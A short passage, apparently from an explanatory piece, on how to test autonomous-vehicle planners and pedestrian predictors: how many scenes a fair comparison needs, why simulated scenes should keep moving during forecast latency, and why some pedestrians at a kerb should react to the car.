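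A tester needs about 160 independent scenes for each planner to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 14% to 5%, the average difference between the planners that Bouzidi and colleagues tested. That is more than three times as many scenes as they ran for each predictor. The scene should also keep moving while the predictor computes, because a pedestrian walks 14 cm during a forecast that takes 100 ms. Some of the pedestrians also have to be at a kerb, where they could still either cross or wait, and be able to respond to what the car does.
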